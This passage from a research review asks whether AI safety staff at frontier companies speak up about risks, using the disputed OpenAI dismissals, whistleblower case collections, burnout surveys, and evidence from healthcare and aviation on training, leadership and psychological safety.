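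The three deny ever giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. They also say they were not the source for The Information's article, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled or who received it. Wang says the company dismissed her for opening an executive's email, but a spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. Investigators could not read the deleted messages, and the researchers could not use them to show that the conversations were harmless. Korbak says that automatic deletion is basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

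Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule on sensitive information, and OpenAI may have enforced that rule more strictly because it found them troublesome. The best test would be whether OpenAI dismissed people who had handled information the same way but had not campaigned on safety. It questioned others during the leak inquiry, but the published accounts don't cover what those people had done or what happened to them. One critic of OpenAI, thezvi, accepts that a company can have legal and ethical reasons for withholding details of a dismissal.

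### A chilling effect

Korbak said that former colleagues told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. In an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three researchers wrote that staff no longer knew where they stood. This evidence is second-hand and comes from people in a dispute with the company. Staff still at OpenAI made no public comment in the first days after the dismissals, according to thezvi. They may have been afraid, but they may also have followed legal advice or believed their employer.

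The dismissals could discourage other staff from raising concerns even if OpenAI's account is accurate. If they raise C, the personal harm from speaking up, from 5 to 20 in the decision rule used earlier, the threshold for speaking up doubles from 25% to (20 + 10) / (50 + 10), or 50%. The increase in C depends on what staff fear will happen to them, and those who don't know which rule their colleagues broke can't be sure they won't be dismissed too. If OpenAI had published a precise rule, such as a ban on discussing model designs on Signal, staff could have obeyed it and still raised their concerns.

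The researchers urged OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, to keep its promise to bring in independent assessors, and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman, calling the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They requested answers by 13 November, according to Constantin. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, but the researchers said the terms gave much less access than Altman had promised, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

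### What staff disclose, and by which route

The dismissals attracted wide coverage, but many concerns become public anonymously. AIWI has published 22 cases of people at AI and large technology companies who raised concerns, six named and 16 anonymous. Besides Kokotajlo, the named people include Jack Poulson, who spent about a month asking questions inside Google about a censored search engine for China and then resigned, and Shane Jones, who warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures. All six raised their concerns internally before going outside the company, and AIWI reports that some change at the company followed in every case.

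Three of the six founded organisations that work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company concerned. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but remains unemployed. According to AIWI, Google pushed out Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, after executives blocked publication of her research. Google said at the time that she had resigned.

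In the 16 anonymous cases, which date from March 2025 to February 2026, insiders went to journalists, often with concerns about particular practices. Six of the cases involve OpenAI and five involve xAI. OpenAI staff said the company had cut safety testing from months to days and had run some tests on earlier versions of models than those it released. More than 30 current and former xAI workers reported that its chatbot, Grok, had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request. According to AIWI, internal channels in each case were missing, inadequate or part of the problem.

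Going to a journalist anonymously doesn't guarantee protection. In one case, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could search internal messages, emails and documents, and used it to compare news articles with these records and work out which employees had seen the leaked information.

AIWI chose the 22 cases from more than 70, using public sources, and did not ask the companies for their side. Change followed all six named disclosures, but this is weak evidence of how often speaking up works, because the collection favours well-known cases, as Beri and Baker's sample of whistleblowers does. AIWI also concludes that anonymous reporting now far outpaces public disclosure, but its anonymous cases end in February 2026. Since then, hundreds of staff have signed the July letter under their own names, and Coxon, Hubinger and Marks have spoken publicly.

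### Why the cases give no rate

Cases like these show how speaking up can harm people and what their colleagues may learn from watching, but they can't show how often AI companies retaliate. That would require knowing how many people raised concerns, including those whose managers listened. Wang guessed that the roughly 1,400 people who eventually signed the July letter were 8–10% of all staff at frontier AI companies, which implies a workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000. There were five disputed dismissals in under three years (Aschenbrenner, Beiermeister, Balesni, Korbak and Wang). Whether that is a lot depends on whether twenty people or thousands raised serious concerns. Milder retaliation, such as a missed promotion or a dull new assignment, would seldom make the news.

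All five dismissals were at OpenAI. The company may treat critics worse than its rivals do, or journalists may watch it more closely.

The cases also can't show how often staff stay silent, because they leave out people who kept quiet about a concern. They do show that silence is far from universal. Korbak criticised OpenAI under his own name while he worked there, and Hubinger and Marks did the same at Anthropic.

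Most of the open dissent has been about the overall danger of AI, which the companies' own leaders acknowledge. The two employees who warned OpenAI about its test monitoring raised a narrower problem that was awkward for their managers. They told executives about it privately, and the public learnt of it only after the attack, from a newspaper that did not name them.

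## Do the findings from other professions hold for AI safety staff?

Almost nobody has tested whether stress, doubt or social pressure changes what AI safety staff think is right, or whether they speak up. There appear to be no controlled experiments on either question, and no studies that follow the same safety staff over time. The nearest research concerns "responsible AI", a broader field that covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do this work at companies. Of these, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They felt that AI ethics had come to matter more, but this doesn't show whether they raised concerns more often.

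Most of the other direct evidence comes from small surveys of AI staff who chose to take part. These surveys can show what staff worry about, but not how common a worry is or whether it stops people from raising concerns.

### What company insiders report

AIWI, the nonprofit that collected the 22 cases of people who raised concerns, has also surveyed employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Karl Koch, described early results in a 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. About half of the respondents had little confidence that they could judge whether something they saw was a serious risk. Koch said that 55% worked at companies that claim to have a whistleblowing policy but did not know the policy existed. None was confident that the government would understand a concern or act on it, and more than 90% could not name an organisation that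 supports whistleblowers.

AIWI does not appear to have published the number of respondents or a written report of this survey. With 20 respondents, a result of 55% would be consistent with a true figure between about 34% and 74%. With 200, the range would be about 48% to 62%.

AIWI recruited respondents through its own network, using a separate link for each company, and later through a public appeal. People who respond to a whistleblowing charity have probably thought about the subject more than their colleagues, so ignorance of company policies may be even more common than the survey suggests. They may also trust their employers less than most staff do.

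AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page asking companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, describes one insider who felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected subtle penalties, rather than dismissal, for using them. A former insider said that managers would automatically find out if someone took training on internal whistleblowing. If that is accurate, staff there could not learn how to report a manager without alerting that manager.

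A second survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University, is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its questions cover what concerns they could raise, how they evaluate them and what stops them from speaking up. Some questions test for details that only an insider would know, to keep out impostors. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer, which protects them but makes it harder to tell how well the results represent each company. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have released any results by early December 2026.

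Company documents are a poor substitute for data from staff, because a written promise doesn't show whether employees believe it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 75% for its speak-up culture because its safety framework promises anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. Yet xAI insiders are among those who have taken concerns to journalists anonymously.

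### Burnout and distress

The researcher Spencer Greenberg described a survey of 80 people who work on AI safety, other threats to humanity's survival, animal welfare and similar causes. Burnout affected 59%, and 68% had trouble switching off from work. Of the respondents, 52% said psychological problems made them at least moderately less effective, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder. Most could still function but found it hard to rest or stay motivated.

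Even in a random sample of 80, the burnout figure could be off by about 11 percentage points either way. This sample was not random, and people under strain may have been more willing to answer. It also mixed AI safety workers with people in quite different jobs, so none of the percentages applies to AI safety staff alone.

People who discussed the results online disagreed about the cause. Some thought working on a possible catastrophe is unusually distressing. Others pointed out that early-career academics report similar problems. In one survey of academics, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. On this view, long hours, competition and insecure jobs could explain much of the strain.

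A defender of the first view replied that AI safety is better funded than academia, so similar levels of distress must have another cause. But many people in AI safety also have insecure jobs. One projection put research fellowship places in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500, many lasting only a few months. There were only about 1,100 full-time positions at AI safety organisations, according to a 2025 estimate. Employees of frontier companies usually have more stable contracts, although their teams may not last. AIWI reports that OpenAI disbanded two safety teams in under two years.

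Long hours and worry about the stakes are hard to separate as causes of distress, because people who think their work could prevent a catastrophe may both work longer and worry more. Comparing safety staff with colleagues who build models at the same company would help, since the two groups have similar pay, hours and job security. If safety staff were no more distressed than these colleagues, their role would be an unlikely cause. If they were more distressed, the cause could still be the stakes, a lack of influence or the kind of person who chooses safety work.

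More specific evidence concerns red-teamers, who test AI models by acting as attackers. A red-teamer may pose as a white supremacist, for example, to see whether a model will produce racist material. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews in which red-teamers described guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and moral injury, even though they knew they were talking to a machine.

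Pendse and colleagues argue that playing the attacker, as red-teamers do, can be harmful in a way that merely viewing disturbing material is not. They cite research on soldiers and slaughterhouse workers, and a virtual-reality version of Milgram's experiment in which participants showed physical signs of stress when they gave shocks to a character they knew was not real. But these studies did not measure how many red-teamers are harmed, and the red-teamers in a study by Anthropic felt positively about the task. The evidence supports a risk of distress, but nobody has shown that the distress changes what red-teamers report. They also need less courage to report a problem than most employees do, because finding and documenting problems is their job.

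### What AI ethics staff say about power

Researchers have interviewed many more people working on AI ethics than people working on catastrophic risks. In 2023 Sanna Ali and colleagues described how AI ethics workers struggled at companies organised around product launches. The workers' goals were hard to quantify, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Those who raised problems took on much of the risk personally.

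Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, studied software engineers more broadly, with 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees across five continents. Even relatively powerful engineers often lacked the power to resolve their ethical concerns because of personal insecurity and their employers' incentives. Widder and colleagues concluded that teaching people to identify ethical problems is not enough, because they also need the power to act on them.

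Newer research describes ethics work that is better organised but faces much the same limits. Deng and colleagues report that ethics testing and documentation used to depend on individual enthusiasts, whereas many companies now have set procedures and dedicated jobs. But more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development. Staff often met resistance from leaders when their work would cost money or delay a launch. Many studies also linked understaffing to burnout.

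Several of the AI practitioners studied in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) described what they called "ethical fatigue", which often set in after managers had repeatedly dismissed concerns about fairness as impractical or unprofitable. This resembles the futility that nurses describe. However, the practitioners were explaining their own feelings, and the study did not follow them to see whether they stopped raising concerns.

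Some developers fail earlier, by not noticing ethical problems. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they had some authority to intervene but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they made. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), over half of 421 developers surveyed by Oslo researchers regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Most said they would turn a blind eye if placed in a compromising position. Safety staff should be better at noticing problems because it is their job, so these two results may apply to them less than the findings about power do.

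Differences between employers are another reason for caution in applying this research to safety staff. A fairness specialist may work for a bank that regards AI ethics as a cost, while a safety researcher may work for a company that says safety is its purpose. Most of the research also concerns Western companies. Only nine of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed included participants from Asia, although several leading AI companies are Chinese.

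### Why uncertainty may matter more

A nurse who doubts a dose can check it against the limit on the label, but AI safety staff seldom have such a limit. The worst harms they are trying to prevent have never happened, so they cannot estimate the danger from past cases, and experts disagree about what counts as a warning sign. Companies set many of their own safety thresholds and can change them. The host of The Cognitive Revolution noted that Anthropic had altered its safety policy a few days before releasing a major model, but said this was not necessarily wrong. Still, an employee who relied on the old threshold would have had to decide whether a problem had been resolved or the company had dropped the rule against it.

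Koch said that respondents worried both about missing a serious problem and about turning a minor one into a crisis. Under the threshold rule for speaking up, the less likely someone is to be right and the more harm a false alarm would do, the stronger the case for silence. The risk of a disaster that could kill millions would favour speaking up, even if the probability were low, provided that speaking up could help prevent it. Employees may not reason this way, because a tiny chance of an enormous harm is hard to think about and easy for a manager to dismiss.

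Much of the conduct that worries AI safety staff is also legal. AIWI argues in *Call on AI companies* that employees who reported a breach of their company's own safety policy might have no legal protection unless the company gave them an enforceable right to it. California's general whistleblower statute covers reports of broken laws, but not of serious risks to public safety that break no law, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. A more recent California law, SB 53, adds protections for AI staff. Still, an inspector who can point to a broken rule has a simpler case than a researcher who must persuade managers that lawful conduct is dangerous.

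Some concerns about AI are less uncertain. Koch said that one frontier company had no working system for monitoring misuse for three to four weeks after a major release. Employees could have checked whether the monitoring was running, even if they disagreed about how much it mattered. AI researchers can also test some worries within hours, whereas the engineers who doubted the O-rings before the Challenger launch could not run new cold-weather tests that evening. Uncertainty is therefore more likely to keep staff silent about how a future model might behave than about whether someone has run a required test.

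### Why hierarchy may matter less

Senior AI researchers have more bargaining power than junior doctors. Widder (2022), in *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it*, wrote that software engineers whose concerns were ignored could find other work with little loss of pay. The findings of the 2023 study by Widder and colleagues were less encouraging. A researcher with savings and competing job offers can risk annoying a manager, but one whose visa depends on the employer may not be able to. Many red-teamers are outside contractors, so a company can stop giving them work.

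AI researchers are also used to arguing. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), every interviewee from a frontier company described regular internal discussion of AI systems that help to build better ones, which is one of the scenarios safety researchers fear most. Such staff seem unlikely to be as cowed as the anaesthesia residents in the transfusion experiment.

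But being free to discuss a danger does not give staff the power to stop a release. A company may welcome debate about superintelligence and still resent a researcher who says that next week's launch is unsafe. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring got a reply about the schedule. An open culture may therefore make staff more likely to speak up without making managers more likely to act. After enough failed attempts, staff could stay silent mainly because they think speaking up is futile, rather than because they are afraid.

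### Money, secrecy and belief in the mission

Many AI staff hold equity, meaning shares or rights to shares in their company. Someone who already owns valuable shares and can sell them may have enough money to resign on principle, while someone still waiting for shares has more to lose. If an employee expects another $1 million in shares and thinks raising a concern carries a 10% chance of being dismissed and losing them, the expected cost of speaking up is $100,000, before counting lost salary.

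Equity can also discourage colleagues from supporting a concern, because a delayed release may cost all of them money. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that such shared rewards could lead staff to censor themselves when outside reviewers ask questions. Equity may also affect judgement. Auditors who merely imagined that a company had hired them were more likely to approve its accounts, so a researcher with a lot of money at stake could sincerely come to see a risk as smaller than it is. But a disaster could destroy the value of the shares, which gives long-term owners a reason to prevent one.

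Secrecy makes it harder to check a doubt with someone else. The host of The Cognitive Revolution described a former OpenAI employee's account of often being unable to tell the person sitting next to him what he was working on. According to *Third Opinion*, AIWI's page about its advice service, insiders repeatedly asked how to get an expert's view of a concern without revealing confidential information. In Asch's experiments, having one ally greatly reduced conformity, but an employee who cannot describe the problem will struggle to find an ally.

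Yet secrecy could reduce the diffusion of responsibility. If only three people have seen a test result, none of them can assume that somebody else will report it. Secrecy would have this effect only if each of them knew how few others had seen the result.

There are few insiders. Koch estimated that a few thousand people worldwide could spot the most serious problems. If someone gains a reputation for disloyalty, every suitable employer might therefore hear about it. But a reputation for courage could spread just as fast, and some nonprofits and rival companies might hire someone because of it.

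Belief in the company's mission has similarly mixed effects. Interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* said "deep believers" in rapid AI progress often move from universities to frontier companies. Someone who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe has a strong reason to warn about it, but if they also believe their own company is the most careful, they may excuse its lapses, reasoning that stopping the company would help a less careful rival.

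Staff may also stay silent now to keep their influence for later. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report for the US State Department that drew on conversations with employees of leading AI companies. Many of those who shared concerns feared they would lose their say in key decisions if they went public. This reasoning can be sound if a more important decision lies ahead and they will speak up when it comes. It can also become a permanent excuse, because there may always be a more important decision ahead. An outsider cannot tell which is the case from a single instance of silence, and the employee may not be able to either.

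### How well each finding transfers

In the table below, "supported" means evidence from AI staff agrees with the finding, even if it comes only from interviews or small surveys. "Plausible" means the finding fits what is known about their work, but nobody has tested it on them. "Unknown" means there are good reasons to expect a different result, or there is no usable evidence.

| Finding from other professions | Transfer to AI safety staff | Main reason |
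|---|---|---|
| People are often unsure whether a danger is serious | Supported | About half of the insiders in the early survey doubted their ability to judge |
| Such doubt keeps people from speaking up | Plausible | AI risks are harder to judge than most, but no study has linked doubt to silence |
| Managers press safety staff over time and cost | Supported | Many interview studies and several public cases describe it |
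| Financial dependence changes what people believe is safe | Plausible | Equity gives staff a strong motive, but nobody has tested its effect |
| Repeated dismissal leaves people discouraged | Supported | AI ethics staff describe it in interviews |
| Discouraged or burnt-out people speak up less | Plausible | The effect is modest in other jobs and untested in this one |
| Dissenting colleagues make refusal easier | Plausible | The effect appeared in very different experiments, though secrecy could weaken it |
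| People give in to a superior's improper order | Unknown | Staff are sought after and argue openly, but may still depend on their employer |
| Acute stress alone has little average effect on ethical conduct | Unknown | The experiments mostly used students and small stakes |
| A given share of people who speak up suffer retaliation | Unknown | Nobody has counted how many AI staff raise concerns |

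All three findings rated "supported" concern conditions that staff describe, such as doubt, pressure and discouragement, and none shows a change in conduct. There is therefore evidence that AI safety staff face several of the same difficulties as other professionals, but much weaker evidence of how those difficulties affect them.

Even if a finding from another profession holds for AI safety staff, the remedy used in that profession might not work for them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper that applies lessons from disasters in other industries to AI, warns against treating a safety culture as a component that companies can install with predictable results. A practice that works among pilots may depend on their shared training, their unions or a regulator that can ground aircraft.

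### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could compare AI safety staff with people who build models at the same companies, which would help separate the effects of safety work from those of the company's pay and culture. They could also compare safety staff with engineers who check the safety of aircraft or medical devices, which would directly test whether findings from another profession apply to AI safety staff.

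In one part of the study, researchers would survey everyone every three months for 18 months, asking how many concerns they had, raised, took further and kept to themselves. The surveys would also measure burnout, fear and the sense that speaking up is futile. Researchers could then test whether a sense of futility in one survey predicted silence in the next, as Knoll and colleagues did with burnout. The counts would also give the missing total needed to calculate how often speaking up leads to retaliation.

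A second part would be an experiment in which each participant read about a possible safety problem. Researchers would randomly vary how clear the danger was, whether a colleague shared the concern, and whether managers had acted on the last warning. They would ask separately how serious the problem was and what the participant would do about it, to see whether each detail changed judgement, intended action or both.

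People often overestimate their own courage, so the third part would observe what participants do. They would agree in advance to staged exercises without knowing what each one tested. In one, they would review a mock safety report with a planted flaw, such as results from an older version of the model, while a senior colleague pressed them to approve it. Researchers would record who noticed the flaw, who mentioned it and who refused to sign. The exercise would need to be realistic, but participants would have to know beforehand that it could not affect their careers.

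The experiment would need a fairly large sample. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people needed in each of two groups is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who speak up in the two groups. If having an ally raised the share from 50% to 65%, the study would need about 166 people in each group. Testing whether an ally's effect differed by 15 percentage points between AI staff and aircraft engineers would take about 330 people in each of four groups, or about 660 from each profession. Having each person respond to several scenes would reduce the number of people needed.

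*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, so large surveys in this field are possible. But safety staff at frontier companies are a much smaller group, and a few details could identify one of them. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), an interview study in another small field, described employers, job titles, technologies and locations only in general terms and gave participants letter codes. A study of AI safety staff would need to protect participants at least that well, and an independent body would have to hold the data so that employers could not see individual answers.

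Researchers could find it harder to get access to AI companies than to design the study. When AIWI campaigned for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information. If only the most open companies took part, the results would make the industry look better than it is. Researchers could recruit some staff directly and compare their answers with those of colleagues their employer invited, but the staged exercises would be difficult to run without a company's help.

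## Which kinds of leadership, training and support help people speak up?

Nearly all the research on helping staff to speak up comes from hospitals, and its results are mixed. *Interventions promoting employee "speaking-up" within healthcare workplaces* (Jones, Blake and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 34 studies and found most of them inconclusive. The vast majority measured what staff thought about speaking up, or what they did in a classroom or simulation, rather than what they did with patients.

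Researchers have run more randomised trials of training than of other measures. There are fewer experiments on how leaders behave and on agreeing in advance when to act, and research on psychological safety is mostly surveys. Support after incidents may relieve distress, but hardly anyone has measured whether it affects speaking up.

### Training in what to say

Most courses assume that people have noticed a danger and want to mention it, and teach them how. They address the last of Rest's four components, carrying out the action.

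Many teach graded assertiveness, which means starting with a mild question and becoming firmer each time the answer fails to settle the matter. One version from aviation, PACE, has four steps: probe, alert, challenge and emergency. A pharmacist at St Vincent's might have used them like this:

| Step | What the pharmacist could say |
|---|---|
| Probe | "The usual dose is at least 200 milligrams. Is there a reason for 100?" |
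| Alert | "I'm worried that 100 milligrams is too low to treat this cancer." |
| Challenge | "I can't find any evidence for this dose. Please change it or show me the evidence." |
| Emergency | "I won't dispense this until the head of department has looked at it." |

A shorter version, CUS, has three phrases: "I'm concerned", "I'm uncomfortable" and "this is a safety issue". CRICO, which insures Harvard's teaching hospitals, advises each work area to agree on a standard way of raising concerns and asks leaders to accept this language. A surgeon who knows the phrases is more likely to hear them as a warning than as rudeness.

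Under the two-challenge rule, as WFSA's *Patient Safety* explains it, a team member whose concern is ignored must raise it again and make sure that the others have heard. If the danger remains, the team member must go to someone in charge or take other action. In the book's example, Dr Harvey questions which side of the body a surgeon is about to operate on. The surgeon replies that he and a nurse have checked and that he is going ahead. Dr Harvey then shows the scans and notes to a senior trainee surgeon, and the two raise the concern together.

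This rule makes persisting a duty, so people no longer have to decide whether it would be rude. But it only helps those who still have doubts after the first answer. It would not have helped anyone at St Vincent's who believed the oncologist's explanation.

In an early simulation study, Pian-Smith and colleagues taught the two-challenge rule to anaesthesia residents, who then challenged other doctors more often and more effectively. However, the researchers had told the residents that they would have chances to practise speaking up (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020, *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*), a warning that doctors don't get before real errors.

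Raemer and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, tested a 50-minute workshop on speaking up in a randomised trial with experienced anaesthesiologists in Boston. Thirty-five took the workshop before a simulated operation and 36 took it afterwards. During the operation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthesiologist each gave them a reason to speak up. The workshop made no significant difference in any of the three situations. O'Donovan and McAuliffe report that only 25% of participants spoke up to the fellow anaesthesiologist.

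A trial of this size could have missed a useful effect. If 25% of untrained doctors speak up, groups of 35 give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 56%, but only about a 27% chance of detecting a rise to 40%.

The doctors' own explanations suggest why teaching people how to word a concern might not be enough. The obstacles they mentioned most often included uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience and the reaction they expected. They said it helped to be certain of the consequences and to get a second opinion. They described knowing the other person well as both an obstacle and a help.

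Other trials had better results. In a study reviewed by Jones and colleagues, Weiss and colleagues compared assertiveness training with a general teamwork course. Anaesthesia nurses and residents were both more likely to speak up after the assertiveness training. Both groups took a course, so the extra attention that comes with training is unlikely to explain the difference on its own.

AHRQ PSNet's *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up* (2023) describes a 2023 meta-analysis that also supports training. The meta-analysis pooled nine studies with 804 nurses and nursing students, and found that trained participants spoke up more than untrained ones, with a standardised difference of 0.58. This would put the average trained nurse at about the 72nd percentile of the untrained group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 1.03 (56th to 85th percentile), so the benefit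 could be slight or very large.

### Confidence and behaviour

Training can change confidence without changing behaviour, or the reverse. According to AHRQ PSNet, the nurses in the 2023 meta-analysis spoke up more but did not become significantly more confident. O'Connor and colleagues found that newly qualified doctors' attitudes to challenging seniors improved after training, but their behaviour did not. However, this was a poor test of behaviour because the researchers observed the doctors breaking bad news to patients and families, which the course had not covered.

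In a randomised trial in Iran, nurses who attended empowerment workshops rated communication on their wards as more open, but they did not say that staff reported more errors or that managers punished errors less. After a course, Korean medical students were more confident about raising their peers' mistakes, but not about raising senior doctors' mistakes. In both cases, the training had the least effect where hierarchy or fear of punishment was strongest.

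A hospital that only asks staff how confident they feel after an assertiveness course can't tell whether they will speak up. *Assertiveness educational interventions for nursing students and nurses* (2023), a review of such courses, recommends watching what people do in simulations or at work instead of asking what they intend to do.

The words also have to suit the setting. Oncology staff in *Trade-offs between voice and silence* found it especially hard to correct a colleague in front of a patient, because they did not want to damage the patient's trust in the colleague. They often used gestures or questions, which the colleague sometimes missed. A firm challenge may work in an operating theatre where the patient is unconscious, but it may frighten a patient who is awake.

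### What leaders do

Leaders can make speaking up less awkward and more likely to work. This mainly affects people who have already recognised a danger and are deciding whether to prioritise it over other aims.

In a trial published in 2014, Maria Barzallo Salazar and colleagues had 55 medical students assist at a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged a randomly chosen group to speak up and discouraged the rest, and later made a mistake. Of the encouraged students, 23 of 28 (82%) spoke up, compared with 8 of 27 (30%) of the discouraged ones. Because the trial compared encouragement with discouragement, encouragement would probably make less difference where the surgeon would otherwise be neutral.

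Leaders also have to invite objections early enough. By the time Reinartz asked for objections in the Challenger teleconference, Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers. It is easier to object when a leader asks "What could go wrong with this plan?" before giving an opinion than when the leader announces a decision and then asks for objections.

Asking for criticism may have little lasting effect if leaders don't act on it. In a field experiment published in 2022, Constantinos Coutifaris and Adam Grant randomly assigned some leaders to ask their teams for feedback and others to share criticism they had received. A year later, sharing criticism had raised psychological safety, but asking for feedback had not. Leaders who asked for feedback had sometimes become defensive or failed to act on it.

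Hospitals have tried to make senior managers more responsive through executive walk-rounds, in which managers visit wards, ask staff about hazards and are supposed to deal with what they hear. Jones and colleagues describe one programme in which the share of participants who said they were reporting more incidents rose from 30% to 90.5% over six years. Managers resolved 96% of the problems staff raised, and other systems had missed 73% of those problems. The study had no measurements from before the programme began, so it is hard to judge how well the programme worked.

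Walk-rounds can also do harm. In some hospitals, executives broke their promises to deal with concerns, which made staff less willing to take part in later programmes. In a British study, the visits turned into inspections of staff. Anita Tucker and Sara Singer tested a similar programme in randomly selected American hospitals and reported in 2015 that, on average, it made performance worse. Results were better where senior managers were responsible for getting problems solved, and where wards started with easy ones.

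These studies suggest that a manager who hears a concern should thank the person, say who will look into it and by when, and report back even if the answer is no. Reporting back gives the person evidence about whether speaking up works. No trial appears to have tested that step by itself.

Middle managers are important in helping staff speak up. Nurse managers in *The ideal-reality gap* wanted more guidance and feedback about speaking up in daily work. The study warns that managers who see a concern as a challenge to their authority may discourage staff from raising more.

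In *The Role of Nurse Managers in Promoting Psychological Safety*, Augusto, Pereira and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 sources and found broad agreement that nurses are more willing to speak up when managers are visible, listen and respond without blame. But most of the studies were surveys taken at a single point in time, and the review did not assess their quality. Augusto and colleagues also note that a heavy workload leaves managers little time to follow up incident reports. Managers may therefore seem indifferent because they are overworked, a problem that training in listening would not solve.

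### Deciding in advance when to act

People can also make some of the difficult decisions before the pressure begins. For example, if they agree in advance that a particular test result means raising a concern, they later need to check only whether that result has occurred, rather than judge whether the situation is bad enough to escalate.

The MERIT study, published in 2005, is the best test of this idea. Researchers randomly assigned 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce an emergency team that staff could call when a patient's breathing, pulse or other signs crossed set limits, or when they were seriously worried about the patient. Staff in these hospitals made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. But they had called the team for only 30% of the patients who crossed the limits and later had an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Deaths and cardiac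 arrests did not fall significantly.

Pilots also ignore triggers. Airlines set limits on speed, height and descent rate for a landing approach, and pilots outside those limits are supposed to abandon the landing and try again. The Flight Safety Foundation has estimated that they do so in only about 3% of cases. When pilots continue anyway, they usually land safely, so they may come to think the limits are too strict, much as safe shuttle flights made damaged O-rings seem acceptable.

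A personal plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y", which psychologists call an implementation intention, may help people keep to a trigger for speaking up. In 2006 Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests and found that people who made such plans were more likely to reach their goals, with a standardised difference of 0.65. Most of the goals were personal, such as exercising or taking medicine, and did not require anyone to confront a superior.

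Before testing a model, a safety team at an AI company could agree that a named person will tell the board's safety committee if monitoring fails for more than a day. The team would decide this before knowing how much a delay would cost, and managers would find it harder to dismiss the concern as one employee's anxiety. But they could still waive the rule, as Mulloy waived the launch restriction on the shuttle for six flights in a row. Researchers do not appear to have tested whether advance commitments make professionals more likely to raise concerns.

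Evidence on rehearsal is also thin. *Systematically analyzing behavior change techniques used in 44 interventions*, a review of ways to reduce unprofessional behaviour among healthcare staff, includes a two-hour session in which 20 nurses rehearsed their responses. In another study, social work students received a wallet card with six steps for difficult conversations. They found the card useful and felt better prepared, but thought the steps too difficult to follow in practice. A single sentence practised aloud may be easier to remember.

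Training in ethical decision-making is meant to help people notice and judge problems, which they must do before they can speak up. In 2017 Logan Watts and colleagues pooled 66 studies of ethics courses in the sciences and found a moderate average benefit. The studies mostly tested knowledge, reasoning or decisions about written cases. Such courses could help someone who would otherwise miss a problem, but they offer less to someone who sees it and is afraid to mention it. The business educator Mary Gentile designed a curriculum, Giving Voice to Values, for people in that situation. Students assume they already know what is right and practise what they would say, whom they would say it to and how they would answer excuses.

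### Psychological safety

Psychological safety should reduce the fear that stops people from acting on a judgement they have already made. The organisational researcher Amy Edmondson became interested in psychological safety while studying medication errors in hospitals. A nurse in one team said people were never afraid to tell the nurse manager about a mistake, while a nurse in another team at the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!"

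*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at a manufacturing company. They rated statements such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you". Edmondson averaged the answers within each team because psychological safety describes a belief that members share. She also measured "learning behaviour", which is broader than speaking up about danger and includes asking for help, seeking feedback and discussing errors.

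Teams with more psychological safety reported much more learning behaviour, with a correlation of 0.80. The correlation fell to 0.60 when managers outside the teams rated the learning behaviour instead, which suggests that asking the same people about both things had inflated the link. Even the lower figure may be too high, because the managers barely distinguished teams that learned from teams that performed well. Their ratings of learning and performance had a correlation of 0.81.

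Later research has confirmed that the link is common but has not established what causes it. Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, combined 136 samples with more than 22,000 people and found that psychological safety was associated with more information sharing and more voluntary helpful behaviour, a category that included speaking up.

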